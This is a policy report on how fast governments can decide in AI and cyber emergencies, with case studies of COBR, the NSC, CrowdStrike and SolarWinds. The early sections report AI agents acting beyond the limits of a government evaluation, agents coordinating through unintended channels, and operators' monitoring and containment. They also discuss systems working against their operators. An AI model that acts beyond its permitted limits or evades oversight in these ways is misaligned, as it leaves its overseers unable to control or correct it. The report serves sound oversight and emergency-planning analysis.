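# How fast governments can decide in an AI emergency: crisis committees, machine-speed incidents and decisions delegated in advance

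## What decision latency is and how it is measured

Decision latency is the time from the start of an event to the moment a government decision about it takes effect. Most governments handle emergencies through committees. Britain has COBR, the ministerial crisis committee that meets in the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, and the United States has the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for security decisions. Before a committee can decide, someone has to notice the event, tell the centre of government, judge how serious it is and get the right people into a room or onto a call. These steps may be too slow for an AI emergency. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026), a major incident involving AI agents could play out "quicker and wider" than those governments have designed their responses for.

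An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and with little human supervision. A month earlier, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had described several incidents involving agents in a statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). Operators left agents to work on a task for hours or days, and in one case hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through channels that nobody had intended them to have. Speed is therefore only part of the difficulty, because an agent that takes each step in seconds can still run for days before anyone checks on it.

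### The stages and their sum

Six stages make up the latency of a decision that a committee takes. Each begins where the one before it ends.

| Stage | Ends when |
|---|---|
| Detection | someone able to act knows that something is wrong |
| Notification | the centre of government learns of it |
| Assessment | officials have judged its scale and nature |
| Convening | the first meeting that can take a decision begins |
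| Decision | the meeting reaches a decision |
| Execution | the decision takes effect |

The total is a plain sum:

L = t(detection) + t(notification) + t(assessment) + t(convening) + t(decision) + t(execution)

The first term is the detection delay. The third and fourth terms together are the convening time, which runs from when the centre is notified to the first meeting with power to decide. Each stage ends at a specific time, so the sum stays exact even when the work overlaps, as when officials keep assessing an event while ministers are travelling.

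Engineers who study automatic defences use a shorter list of steps. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) examined how to stop a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It defined reaction time as the time needed to detect malicious activity, pass the information to every participating machine and activate the defence. Those steps correspond to detection, notification and execution. The design omits assessment, convening and a separate decision because nobody has to meet. The idea of timing the whole interval also has a history in business computing. According to TDAN's *Business Rules* (2008), the analyst Richard Hackathorn treated the value of information as a function of the time between an event and the action that follows.

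Because the total is the sum of the times each stage takes, speeding up one stage helps little if another takes most of the time. Computer designers call this Amdahl's law. If a stage takes a share p of the total and becomes s times faster, the new total is (1 − p + p/s) times the old one.

Delay can occur at different stages of a response. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 incident, disclosed by OpenAI, in which most of the delay came after human review began. The company's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after the review started. This last stage took 150 of at most 168 minutes, so 92% of the delay would have remained even if detection had been ten times as fast.

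The other incident took place at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute says agents in one of its own evaluations acted beyond the limits of the test between 25 and 28 July. Staff detected this on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*. Detection took up nearly all of the roughly three days, so an instant off switch would have saved only about an hour.

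Automated tools tend to shorten the stages that were already short. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026), language models analysed the traces of an attack in under a minute, while human decisions and approvals typically take up most of the total response time. Carrying out the response also takes some minimum time. *AIR* (2026), a system that automatically handles incidents involving AI agents, usually took about as long to contain the damage and restore the environment as the agent had taken to do its task.

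The time a stage takes can also vary with the workload. Anthropic's staff review about 50 flagged transcripts a week, and Pistillo and colleagues point out that an incident producing 5,000 flags would take years to clear at that rate (100 weeks, or about two years). They grant that a company could speed up its reviews in an emergency, but doubt it could keep pace with a severe one. Latency measured under normal conditions may therefore be a poor guide to latency in an emergency.

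### Why delay matters

Suppose that harm doubles every d hours and that action, when it comes after T hours, stops it completely. The harm by then is

H(T) = H(0) × 2^(T/d)

where H(0) is the harm at the start. With d = 1 hour, a delay of one hour doubles the initial harm and a delay of seven hours multiplies it by 128. If harm doubles only once a day, the same seven hours add about 22%. A committee that meets seven hours after the alarm is thus quick enough for one emergency and hopeless for another, and the doubling time decides which.

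The model also qualifies Amdahl's law. If harm doubles every hour, each hour saved halves the final harm, whichever stage it comes from. Cutting time from a short stage is therefore worthwhile even if a longer one is unchanged, as long as some of the harm can still be prevented.

That proviso matters because nothing doubles for ever. Worms are the best-documented case. Moore and colleagues describe their spread with an equation from epidemiology:

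di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here i is the infected share of all vulnerable machines, and β is the rate at which one infected machine infects others while nearly all of them are still healthy. At first i grows exponentially. Growth later slows to a stop because most of the machines the worm reaches are already infected, so i follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve.

*Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* gives a β of 1.8 per hour for Code-Red, a worm that infected almost 360,000 machines over fourteen hours in July 2001. At that rate, infections at first double about every 23 minutes. Starting from a single infected machine, the logistic equation predicts that the worm will have infected 2% of the vulnerable machines after five hours, 12% after six, 45% after seven, 83% after eight and 97% after nine. Pure doubling would predict some 1.8 million infections after eight hours, five times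 the number of vulnerable machines. The harm done by an hour's delay therefore depends heavily on which hour it is. Most of the machines are infected between the sixth and the eighth hour, and a decision to block the worm after the ninth protects very few.

How long a defender can wait also depends on the remedy. Slides from CAIDA, an internet research centre in San Diego, set the target of holding a worm to 10% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours. To meet it, a defence that blocks traffic from infected machines has to react within 25 minutes, while one that recognises and blocks the worm's own code has three hours. The first has less time because its list of infected addresses goes out of date with each new infection, while a single description of the code covers every copy. Moore and colleagues concluded that containment had to be automatic, happen within minutes and cover nearly all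 internet paths. They also found that most realistic deployments would be unable to contain some aggressive worms.

In other cases the doubling model does not fit. Slammer, a worm of January 2003, doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and reached 75,000 machines in under half an hour, according to *Global Spread of Infectious Diseases*. No committee could have met while blocking it still mattered. Some attacks do their damage in one step, so there is no growth to interrupt. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites the security firms CrowdStrike and Mandiant on attackers who moved from one machine to the next in 27 seconds and handed over access in 22 seconds. A response after seven minutes would be too late to stop such a step, as would one after seven hours, although either may still prevent the next step. Other incidents stop by themselves, as when an agent's run reaches its time limit, and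 the committee's delay then adds no harm. An opponent who adapts can also change d during the incident. The formula is useful for considering how much an hour's delay matters, but it cannot be used to forecast anything until someone has estimated d and the point of saturation.

### Kinds of crisis and kinds of decision

The UK government's crisis handbook, *The Amber Book* (2025), distinguishes "rapid onset" from "rising tide" crises. A rapid-onset crisis arrives with little or no warning, as a cyber-attack on the health and social care system might. A rising-tide crisis builds over days, weeks or months, like an infectious disease spreading abroad. In a rapid-onset crisis, delay at any stage matters. In a rising-tide crisis, officials usually have time to meet, and the danger is that they notice the problem late or put off a decision because it doesn't seem urgent on any particular day.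 Computer intrusions fit these categories badly because an intruder may spend months inside a network unseen and then do all the damage in an afternoon.

Some harms also have no clear start, which leaves no moment from which to measure latency. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested a set of escalation criteria on ten AI incidents. The criteria worked best for events with a clear onset and poorly for what the paper calls standing conditions, such as the roughly 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users who, by OpenAI's figures, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing from banks, which compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when losses pass a set tolerance. Latency could then be measured from the moment a harm passes its tolerance, though someone has to choose that tolerance.

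Crisis decisions also serve two purposes, containment and consequence management. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) defines containment as the steps needed to arrest an ongoing incident, chiefly by cutting off the computing, networks and power on which an AI system depends. Consequence management means dealing with the effects on people and services, such as by keeping hospitals open, restoring payments and telling the public what to do. Containment may have to happen within minutes, depending on how fast the harm grows. The deadline for consequence management depends on how long people can go without the service, which is often hours or days, and late help is still useful. After Code-Red, most machine owners took sixteen days to close the hole the worm had used. Closing it was still worthwhile, though far too late to slow the outbreak.

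An operator, meaning the company or agency that runs the system, can see it and switch it off. In both of the 2026 incidents above, the operator decided to stop, and no crisis committee had to meet. (The AI Security Institute is part of the government, but it was acting as the operator of its own test.) A committee is further from the controls and learns of the event later, but it has authority over matters that no operator controls, such as the use of emergency powers or the order in which regions get help. The UK government's rule is that decisions should be made at the lowest appropriate level, with coordination at the highest necessary level. Operators therefore do much of the work of containing an incident, and committees do much of the work of managing its consequences. The hard cases are those in which the operator cannot or will not stop the system, or has not noticed the problem.

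The most extreme of these is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and people find control hard or impossible to regain. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a policy practitioner who said the term remains "poorly defined to date", and on a loose reading even a chatbot that slips past one safety rule would count. Gruetzemacher follows the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Pistillo and colleagues also count temporary loss, and describe the incidents of 2026 as the first real-world series of "bounded" loss of control, meaning loss that is serious but can be contained. Under the report's stricter definition, a run that its operator ends within three hours does not qualify.

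Gruetzemacher expects some losses of control to happen faster than people can make decisions. When the loss is accidental, such as when automated systems set off escalating reactions in each other, the paper recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic, temporary halts that give people time to think. If a system is working against its operators, the paper recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, each requiring authorisation, because the system will adapt to any fixed response.

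Two other arrangements are meant to shorten particular terms of the sum. A standing channel is a contact route between companies and government that both sides have agreed on and staffed before an incident. It shortens notification, and perhaps assessment if the company's engineers are on the line, but it doesn't help when the company itself has missed the event. A pre-delegated decision is one for which officials have fixed the trigger, the action and the responsible person or machine in advance, so nobody needs to call a meeting. The trigger is the observable condition that puts the decision into effect, and it can be met before any harm occurs. Gomez and colleagues cite the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

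Pre-delegation eliminates the time spent convening and moves most of the assessment and the decision to before the event. Detection and execution still take time. The chance of error also remains, since assessment is also when officials discover that an alarm is false or that the remedy would hurt the wrong people. Even the simple defences that Moore and colleagues simulated carry this risk, because a wrong entry in a blocking list cuts off a machine that was never infected.

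## COBR and the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

In Britain, officials do much of the assessment before COBR meets. The April 2025 edition of the UK government's Amber Book sets out the steps, in order, from the first report to the first meeting and assigns each to an office. It sets no time limits. Officials must act "as soon as practical" or "at the earliest opportunity", so finding out how long an activation takes means looking at past cases.

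### From the first report to the first meeting

The emergency services, councils and the NHS handle most emergencies locally, without COBR, on the principle that decisions should be made at the lowest appropriate level. When local responders need help from central government, a single ministry coordinates it as the lead government department, usually the one that already makes policy on the risk. The Treasury leads when something disrupts critical financial services, and the environment department leads on a serious flood until the housing and local government department takes over the recovery. COBR handles crises that are too much for the lead department or that need ministers to agree across several departments. Even then, the lead department remains responsible for dealing with the cause of the crisis and its main effect, while the Cabinet Office coordinates the overall response.

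A Cabinet Office team, the National Security Watchkeepers, monitors the news and other open sources round the clock and raises the alarm. Departments and local responders can also raise it, or it can be triggered when an event crosses a threshold set in a response plan.

Cabinet Office officials then assess how seriously the incident harms people, the environment or essential services, how many sectors it affects, and whether the lead department can cope. They also consider interest from Parliament, the press and the public, and any effects on British people abroad. The thresholds for COBR are descriptions without figures, such as "consequences felt nationally", so two careful officials could disagree about whether an event has met them.

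If they judge that it has, the Cabinet Office advises the Prime Minister's Office to activate COBR. The Prime Minister's Office then decides, taking the lead department's advice as well. A trigger written into a response plan may save officials some of the assessment, but it leads only to the same advice. The Prime Minister's Office still has to decide, so activating COBR is not a pre-delegated decision in the sense used here. The guidance favours activation in doubtful cases because officials can always stand COBR down again.

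After that the Cabinet Office agrees a time, an attendance list and an agenda with the chair, and sends departments a calling notice. COBR has no fixed membership, but those who attend need the authority to commit their departments' resources at short notice. Officials normally meet first to work out which questions ministers must settle. Ministers then meet as a Cabinet committee whose decisions bind the whole government. A crisis with a scientific side can also involve a meeting of SAGE, the government's emergency panel of scientific advisers, which typically meets before COBR.

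The timing of COBR meetings may also depend on when ministers are free, although officials can start without them, according to the Institute for Government's *COBR (COBRA)*. On 11 September 2001 the cabinet secretary, Richard Wilson, chaired the meeting until ministers, and later the prime minister, could attend.

### The rhythm from day two

Once COBR is running, the Amber Book suggests a daily cycle from the second day of a response. The cycle centres on the Commonly Recognised Information Picture, a single agreed summary of the facts.

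| Hours into the day's cycle | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | COBR's secretariat holds a short meeting |
| 1 | Departments send in their information |
| 2 | The secretariat issues the common picture |
| 3 | Officials meet |
| 5 | Departments send in a second round of information |
| 6 | The secretariat issues a second common picture |
| 7 | Ministers meet |

This routine is for a sustained crisis. COBR can hold its first meeting in much less than the seven hours, as it did in 2005. The Cabinet Office sets the actual schedule for each crisis. It can run day and night at the start, and departments must be ready to attend at short notice.

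Under this cycle, ministers meeting at hour seven work from figures that departments sent in two hours earlier. If the cycle repeats every 24 hours, a development just after the second round will miss that day's written picture. Officials will not discuss it at a scheduled meeting for another 22 hours, or ministers for another 26, unless someone raises it in person at a meeting or calls an extra one. That delay is tolerable during a long strike, but a fast software failure could begin and end between two meetings.

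### The update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike is an American security company whose Falcon software runs on its customers' computers and watches for attacks. Early on Friday 19 July 2024, the company sent Windows machines an update that made them crash.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains how the faulty update reached customers. Changes to the Falcon program went first to CrowdStrike's own computers and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The update of 19 July was instead a file of settings for detecting new kinds of behaviour. CrowdStrike sent such files out without these stages because they were meant to keep pace with attackers. An automatic checker should have rejected the file, but a bug in the checker let it through. Staff trusted the checker, partly because the same type of file had passed a stress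 test in March and four earlier examples had worked. When Falcon loaded the new file, it tried to read memory outside the permitted range, which crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC (05:09 in Britain) and withdrew it at 05:27 UTC (06:27). Machines that connected after that were unaffected. In those 78 minutes the file disabled 8.5 million devices, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft figures reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024). That is an average of about 109,000 a minute. Computers collected the file from CrowdStrike and did not infect one another, so the total did not follow the S-shaped curve of a worm.

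COBR officials met later that Friday morning and were due to meet again later in the day, according to *Whitehall crisis officials working on IT outage, Cabinet minister says* (Wingate, 2024). Neither that report nor the government's statements to Parliament give the hour of the first meeting. If "morning" means before noon, it began at most 6 hours and 51 minutes after the release and 5 hours and 33 minutes after the withdrawal. No account suggests that it began before 06:27, while machines were still downloading the file.

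Ministers did not meet as COBR on the Friday morning of the outage, and had no plans to at that point. Officials briefed them instead. Asked why Keir Starmer had not called a meeting, the prime minister's spokesperson pointed to a visit by Ukraine's president, according to Reuters' *UK's Starmer being kept updated on IT outage* (2024).

The US government was no quicker. The Record's *IT teams scramble to recover from CrowdStrike incident* quotes Anne Neuberger, who led on cybersecurity at the White House, saying that the day began with a 4 a.m. call from the Situation Room. The article does not give the time zone, and she was speaking at a conference in Aspen, Colorado. The call came about two and a half hours after CrowdStrike withdrew the file if she meant Washington time, or about four and a half hours after if she meant Colorado time.

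### What was left for COBR to decide

By the time COBR met, CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file, but the damaged machines were still down. One urgent question was whether the failure was an attack, since an attacker might still be inside the affected networks. The minister Ellie Reeves told MPs in the House of Commons debate *CrowdStrike* (2024) that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, quickly established that it was not. CrowdStrike published a fix on Friday morning, but somebody had to apply it by hand to each affected device or system.

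Repair therefore took far longer than the failure itself. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows sensors, the copies of Falcon on customers' machines, were back online by the evening of 29 July. That was nearly eleven days after the release, and the 78 minutes were 0.5% of that time.

In Britain the outage cut many GP surgeries off from patient records, test results and appointments. It blanked live departure boards at railway stations during the morning rush and stopped card payments at small businesses. One MP said that 171 flights were cancelled and that about two thirds of GP surgeries in Northern Ireland had problems. The people running these services used their fallback plans. GPs wrote paper prescriptions and shops took cash. The 999 and 111 lines kept working.

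That left COBR to manage the consequences. Reeves said that officials held two COBR meetings on the Friday to coordinate the response, and that others met over the weekend to follow the recovery. Officials from the devolved administrations took part, according to the government's answer in the House of Lords (2024). Reeves did not name any decision made at either COBR meeting, so nobody outside government can work out the decision latency of the British response. The public record shows officials monitoring services and checking that continuity plans were working, which is useful and may have been all the situation required.

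### The morning of 7 July 2005

Far better records exist for the London bombings. The House of Commons' *Report of the Official Account of the Bombings in London* (2006) gives a timetable for the day, starting with three explosions on the Underground at about 08:50. Early reports attributed them to power surges, among other causes. At 09:29 the Metropolitan Police declared a major incident and said it was too early to know what had happened. COBR opened a minute later, with police and officials from the relevant departments present. The fourth bomb went off on a bus at 09:47, and at 10:00 the home secretary, Charles Clarke, chaired a meeting in COBR.

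| | 7 July 2005 | 19 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the event | about 08:50 | 05:09 |
| COBR opens or officials first meet | 09:30 (40 minutes) | morning, hour not published |
| Last explosion, or withdrawal of the file | 09:47 (57 minutes) | 06:27 (78 minutes) |
| First meeting with a minister in the chair | 10:00 (70 minutes) | none recorded |

All times are in British time, and the figures in brackets show the time since the event began. The account does not record when someone told the Cabinet Office, so these figures include detection and notification, and convening alone must have taken less time.

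Forty minutes is probably a flattering figure. COBR was already set up that week to deal with any trouble at the G8 summit in Gleneagles, and the police had a senior command team in place for the same reason. Nor did anyone need technical knowledge to see that something had gone badly wrong in central London. Even so, the morning shows that COBR can start work before anyone has finished the assessment. Officials gathered while the cause was still uncertain, and nobody waited for proof of terrorism. (Neither case tests the current Amber Book, whose first edition dates from 2010 and whose present one is younger than the CrowdStrike outage.)

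If COBR had moved at the same pace in 2024, officials would have gathered at 05:49 and a minister would have taken the chair at 06:19, eight minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew the file. Assuming machines failed at an even rate, about 90% of the 8.5 million affected machines would have been down by then. An order from the minister, obeyed instantly, would have saved at most about 870,000 of them. An order from the officials at 05:49 could have saved nearly half.

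But the government could not have carried out such an order, because only CrowdStrike could withdraw the file. Officials might have told the public to keep Windows machines switched off, but they would first have had to know the cause. Once CrowdStrike knew the cause, it could remove the file faster than officials could warn millions of offices before they opened. Faster convening would have let ministers start dealing with the consequences earlier, but it probably would not have reduced the number of broken machines.

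A standing channel would have had much the same effect. The United States had one in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership between companies and the American cyber-defence agency, CISA. CrowdStrike was already a member. Through the partnership, CISA passed on repair guidance and held online sessions for more than 1,000 federal representatives, according to its *JCDC’s Industry-Government Collaboration Speeds Mitigation of CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024). This helped with repairs but did not shorten the 78 minutes CrowdStrike took to notice and undo its own mistake.

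A slower release would have made more difference. CrowdStrike has since promised to send such files to a small group of machines first and widen the group in steps while watching for problems. If the first group had been 1% of the machines that failed, and the company had still taken 78 minutes to react, about 85,000 would have crashed. A staged release also delays protection against new kinds of attack for everyone outside the first group, which is why CrowdStrike had not used one before.

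### What a committee does well once the fault is fixed

Most of the work the Amber Book gives COBR comes after containment. According to *The Little Amber Book* (2025), the UK government's summary of the longer text, COBR's priorities once active are to establish a shared understanding of the situation, set objectives, take urgent decisions about the consequences and agree what to tell the public.

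A shared understanding of an incident is hard to get. In July 2024 the health department could see what was happening to surgeries and the transport department what was happening to trains, but somebody had to combine the information. Even three days later, the MP Kit Malthouse complained that members found it difficult to grasp the full impact and asked for a report sector by sector. Ministers who reviewed the 2005 bombings two weeks afterwards had similar concerns, including closing and reopening the transport system, the capacity of the telephone line for people seeking relatives, the mobile network and support for victims' families. Most of these involved several organisations.

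There is some evidence that COBR improves this kind of work. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in a crisis* cites the Pitt Review of the summer 2007 floods, which compared the response in June, when the government did not activate COBR, with the response to similar floods in July, when it did. The review found the July response "better co-ordinated and more focused". This is a single comparison, and the responders in July also had a month's recent practice. George Eustice, a junior environment minister during the 2014 floods, said that local authorities had been caught out over Christmas and that a COBR meeting was a way to "get things moving".

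A committee can also make decisions that no single operator can make alone. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, COBR decided to close British airspace at once. The CrowdStrike outage seems to have required no comparable decision. The government's statements give no sign, for instance, that hospitals and airports were competing for scarce engineers.

Public advice is needed quickly even when the repair is slow. On the day of the outage, the NCSC's *Major IT outage* (2024) warned of fraudulent messages exploiting it, which the withdrawal of the file did not prevent. The NCSC could issue that warning itself, but advice that covers several services takes more coordination, as does keeping it up to date over a long recovery. Cyber Daily's *National Coordination Mechanism continues to meet over CrowdStrike outage* reported that Australia's equivalent committee was still meeting on the Sunday,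 when the minister in charge, Clare O'Neil, expected some sectors to have teething problems for another week or two.

All these meetings take up time, often that of the people doing the repairs. Clarke, who had chaired COBR on the morning of the bombings, later warned against letting it take up "the energies of the key operational people". Andy Hayman, a former assistant commissioner of the Metropolitan Police, feared that operational staff would run around servicing meetings and achieve nothing. The warning applies with some force to the CrowdStrike outage, because engineers had to fix machines one at a time and briefing a committee would have taken them away from that work. On that reasoning, the government was probably right in July 2024 to leave COBR to officials and keep ministers informed by other means.

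## The US National Security Council, SolarWinds and the delegation of cyber operations

In the United States, a decision shared by several departments can pass through three levels of committee before it reaches the president. How far it goes depends mostly on whether the departments agree. The current rules are in the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), a presidential memorandum of 20 January 2025 known as NSPM-1.

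### How a decision climbs

| Level | Who attends | Who chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy coordination committee | mainly assistant secretaries | a member of the NSC staff |
| Deputies Committee | the second-in-command of each department | the principal deputy national security adviser |
| Principals Committee | Cabinet members | the national security adviser |
| National Security Council | the president, vice president and Cabinet members | the president |

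The coordination committees work out options and pass them up. Deputies check the analysis and settle what they can. The principals can decide a matter themselves if everyone with a vote backs the same option or abstains. Otherwise, it goes to the full council. The principals also vote separately on whether the president needs to be involved, and a single member who thinks so can send the matter up even when all of them agree on what to do.

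NSPM-1 sets no time limit for a decision at any level. Its only deadlines concern the minutes of meetings, such as the three business days a member has to dispute them.

Kelly Adams-Smith, who helped to run this process as the NSC's deputy executive secretary from 2011 to 2013, describes a further tier at the bottom, made up of deputy assistant secretaries. By tradition, officials try to decide at the lowest level they can and send up only the disputes they cannot resolve. Meetings with the president are fairly rare and usually come after long deliberation, as in 2011, when Barack Obama held a series of them before approving the raid on Osama bin Laden. At each level, somebody has to write and circulate papers, each department has to settle its own position, and the chair has to find a time when members can meet. An unresolved dispute adds delay because officials have to repeat these steps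 one level higher.

NSPM-1 does not require an issue to start at the lower levels, so an emergency can go straight to the principals. The national security adviser can call them together and choose who attends, and the president can join any meeting. The principals can also settle a matter without the president if the law or the president has delegated it to one of them. This exception has been important for military cyber operations since 2018.

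### A smaller staff

These committees depend on the staff who prepare them, and the second Trump administration has cut that staff heavily. *The Purge* (Curlee, 2026) counts 186 policy staff at the end of Joe Biden's term and fewer than 50 by June 2025. Julia Curlee was the NSC's acting senior director for intelligence programs until the White House removed her in April 2025, and she strongly criticizes the cuts. Axios' *Trump, Rubio take aim at National Security Council's "Deep State"* (2025) reported a plan to halve a staff of 350. The totals differ partly because some counts include the Situation Room, record-keepers and administrators, as Adams-Smith explains. Later in 2025 the White House started hiring again, according to *Trump Administration Restaffs National Security Council After Cutting Its Size* (Sullivan, Lai and Drozdiak, 2025).

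Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, has also led the NSC since May 2025, at first in an acting role until Donald Trump formally appointed him in September 2026 (NewsRadio WFLA, *President Trump Appoints Marco Rubio As National Security Adviser*, 2026). One deputy adviser, Robert Gabriel, left in May 2026 (Slattery, Pamuk and Landay, *White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up*, 2026), and another, Andy Baker, left in August (Slattery, *White House national security official to depart administration*, 2026). In November the White House chose Jay Clayton to run its cyber office until the Senate confirms a permanent director (DiMolfetta, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, 2026). Clayton was already director of national intelligence and head of the president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force.

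Giving one person several jobs probably makes meetings quicker to convene, since fewer people have to be found. The drawback is more likely to be weaker assessment. Curlee writes that the White House suspended working-level meetings early in 2025 and that they never returned to their normal schedule. The principals kept meeting, but with less analysis to work from. Slattery, Pamuk and Landay found that most NSC staff had no part in key decisions, though they thought Rubio's new appointments might restore some of the council's influence.

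The situation is less bleak for cyber incidents. Curlee reports that the Homeland Security Council took on cyber policy and that White House sources described it as running "like clockwork". The working level also still exists, at least formally. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) ordered a new coordination committee, under the rules of NSPM-1, for the security of military, intelligence and other sensitive government systems.

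*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommended a permanent working group on AI and national security, co-led by the NSC. It also recommended that officials write contingency plans for AI scenarios so that policy could move faster. Officials would then have done some of the assessment before an event, but somebody on the NSC staff would need time to write the plans and keep them current.

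### Who can form a coordination group

The US government can coordinate its response to a serious cyber incident without a meeting of the principals. The White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), known as PPD-41, created the Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which brings together the agencies working on an incident and, where useful, the companies involved. The group is for "significant" incidents, meaning those likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or health and safety. The definition doesn't require an attacker, so an incident in which an AI agent damaged networks by accident could qualify.

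The Principals Committee or the Deputies Committee can order a group to be formed. So can the Cyber Response Group, a standing committee of senior officials from the departments concerned. Two agencies that normally sit on the Cyber Response Group can also have one formed by asking for it. The directive makes a group compulsory in one situation, when a significant incident affects an operator on a list the homeland security secretary has drawn up in advance. The list covers infrastructure where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects.

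This compulsory case is close to a pre-delegated decision because the trigger and the action are fixed beforehand. But someone still has to judge that the incident is significant, and the action is only to set up a group. PPD-41 leaves each agency in control of its own staff and equipment, so the group can coordinate a shutdown but cannot order one. Disputes go to the Cyber Response Group. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) has that committee make recommendations to the deputies if it needs guidance from above, which returns the matter to the usual committee hierarchy.

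PPD-41 is probably still in force. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reported in December 2025 that the White House planned to re-examine it, but no replacement has become public. Parts of it are out of date. The annex makes the White House cybersecurity coordinator, "or an equivalent successor", chair of the Cyber Response Group, but the first Trump administration abolished the coordinator's post in 2018. NSPM-1 also overrides older directives on the NSC's organisation wherever they conflict with it. A request from two agencies is the route least affected by these changes, and so the most dependable one while the NSC is short of staff.

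### SolarWinds: months to detect, days to organise

The best-known use of PPD-41 came in December 2020. SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps large organisations monitor their networks. Intruders got into its systems and hid malicious code in an Orion update, which up to 18,000 customers installed. The intruders then chose a much smaller number to spy on. In February 2021 the White House said these were nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

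| Date | Event | Days since the update went out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September 2019 | Intruders first enter SolarWinds' systems | 204 days before |
| 26 March 2020 | Customers start to receive the tainted update | 0 |
| Late May 2020 | The Justice Department notices odd traffic from an Orion server | about 60 |
| 8 December 2020 | The security firm FireEye announces that hackers have stolen its tools | 257 |
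| 12 December 2020 | FireEye tells SolarWinds about the malicious code | 261 |
| 13 December 2020 | The two companies go public, and CISA issues an emergency directive | 262 |
| 15 December 2020 | The NSC announces a Cyber Unified Coordination Group | 264 |

SolarWinds learned of the code 261 days after it started to reach customers, and the government announced its coordination group three days later. Even if the group had existed when FireEye called, the spies would still have had more than eight months inside some networks. The NSC also responded quickly. Reuters reported at the time that it had met at the White House on Saturday 12 December, the day before the public knew. The FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which led the new group, confirmed its formation in a joint statement on 16 December.

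Late on Sunday 13 December, two days before the group was formed, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions of Orion immediately and report back by noon on Monday. This order did more than any other decision to contain the intrusion inside government. CISA did not need a committee's approval because it was exercising a power to issue such orders that Congress had already given the homeland security secretary. If the order had been a mistake, network managers would have been inconvenienced by losing a monitoring tool, but they could have reconnected it.

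NSPM-12 gives the director of the National Security Agency a similar power over the more sensitive systems that CISA's orders do not cover. The director may tell an agency to take any lawful action to protect such a system from a known or reasonably suspected substantial threat. Both powers establish in advance who decides, but that official must still judge when to act and choose what to do, so the decision is delegated but not pre-delegated in the strict sense. Both still save the time needed to convene a committee.

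Neither power extends to private networks, where companies did the early work. Microsoft, FireEye and the domain registrar GoDaddy took over a web address that the malicious code contacted and used it to disable the original code, but not the other back doors that the intruders had since installed.

Whether a standing channel would have helped depends on what happened in May. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2023 that the Justice Department, having noticed the odd traffic, brought in outside investigators, who contacted SolarWinds. The company's engineers looked for a flaw in their software but found none, and the discussions had stopped by July. The government and the company were therefore discussing the right product about six months before the disclosure. Detection at the department took about 60 days, and most of the remaining 200 days passed without anyone finishing the assessment.

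A phone line between one agency and one company would not have changed that, but sharing cases more widely might have. Two other security firms, Volexity and Palo Alto Networks, also ran into the intruders during 2020 without tracing them to the update. Each had one puzzling case, and a shared place to compare them could have made it easier to see that Orion was the common factor. This is a guess made with hindsight, since such a place would also have received many puzzling cases that had nothing to do with SolarWinds.

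The slowest decision was how to respond to the government behind the intrusion. On 5 January 2021 the agencies said that the intruders were probably Russian. On 15 April, 123 days after the disclosure and under a new president, the United States formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service and announced sanctions. The White House stood down the coordination group four days later. The delay in imposing sanctions exposed no more machines and allowed time for intelligence work and talks with allies.

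### From committee approval to delegated authority

A government rarely needs another country's consent to defend its own networks, but it may need consent to enter foreign ones. Until 2018, the United States put operations in foreign networks through the full set of committees under Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), which Obama issued in 2012. Alexus Grynkewich, a general on the Joint Staff, later said that a proposal had to go from a policy coordination committee to the deputies and then to the principals, and that "anyone could stop the process at any point".

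That is slow because departments that each object rarely can together hold up most proposals. Suppose ten departments review a proposal, and each has an independent 5% chance of objecting. All ten will agree about 60% of the time (0.95^10). If three committees in turn apply the same test, only about 21% of proposals will pass without an objection (0.95^30). The true share would be higher, because a department that is content at the first level will probably stay content.

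In 2018 Trump replaced PPD-20 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). It is classified, but the Pentagon's general counsel said in 2020 that it allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. Other departments are still consulted, but the official who holds the authority now runs the consultation instead of the NSC.

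A person still decides on each operation, so this too falls short of pre-delegation. The memorandum makes it faster to convene and decide by moving both steps to a lower level, but it does not speed up detection.

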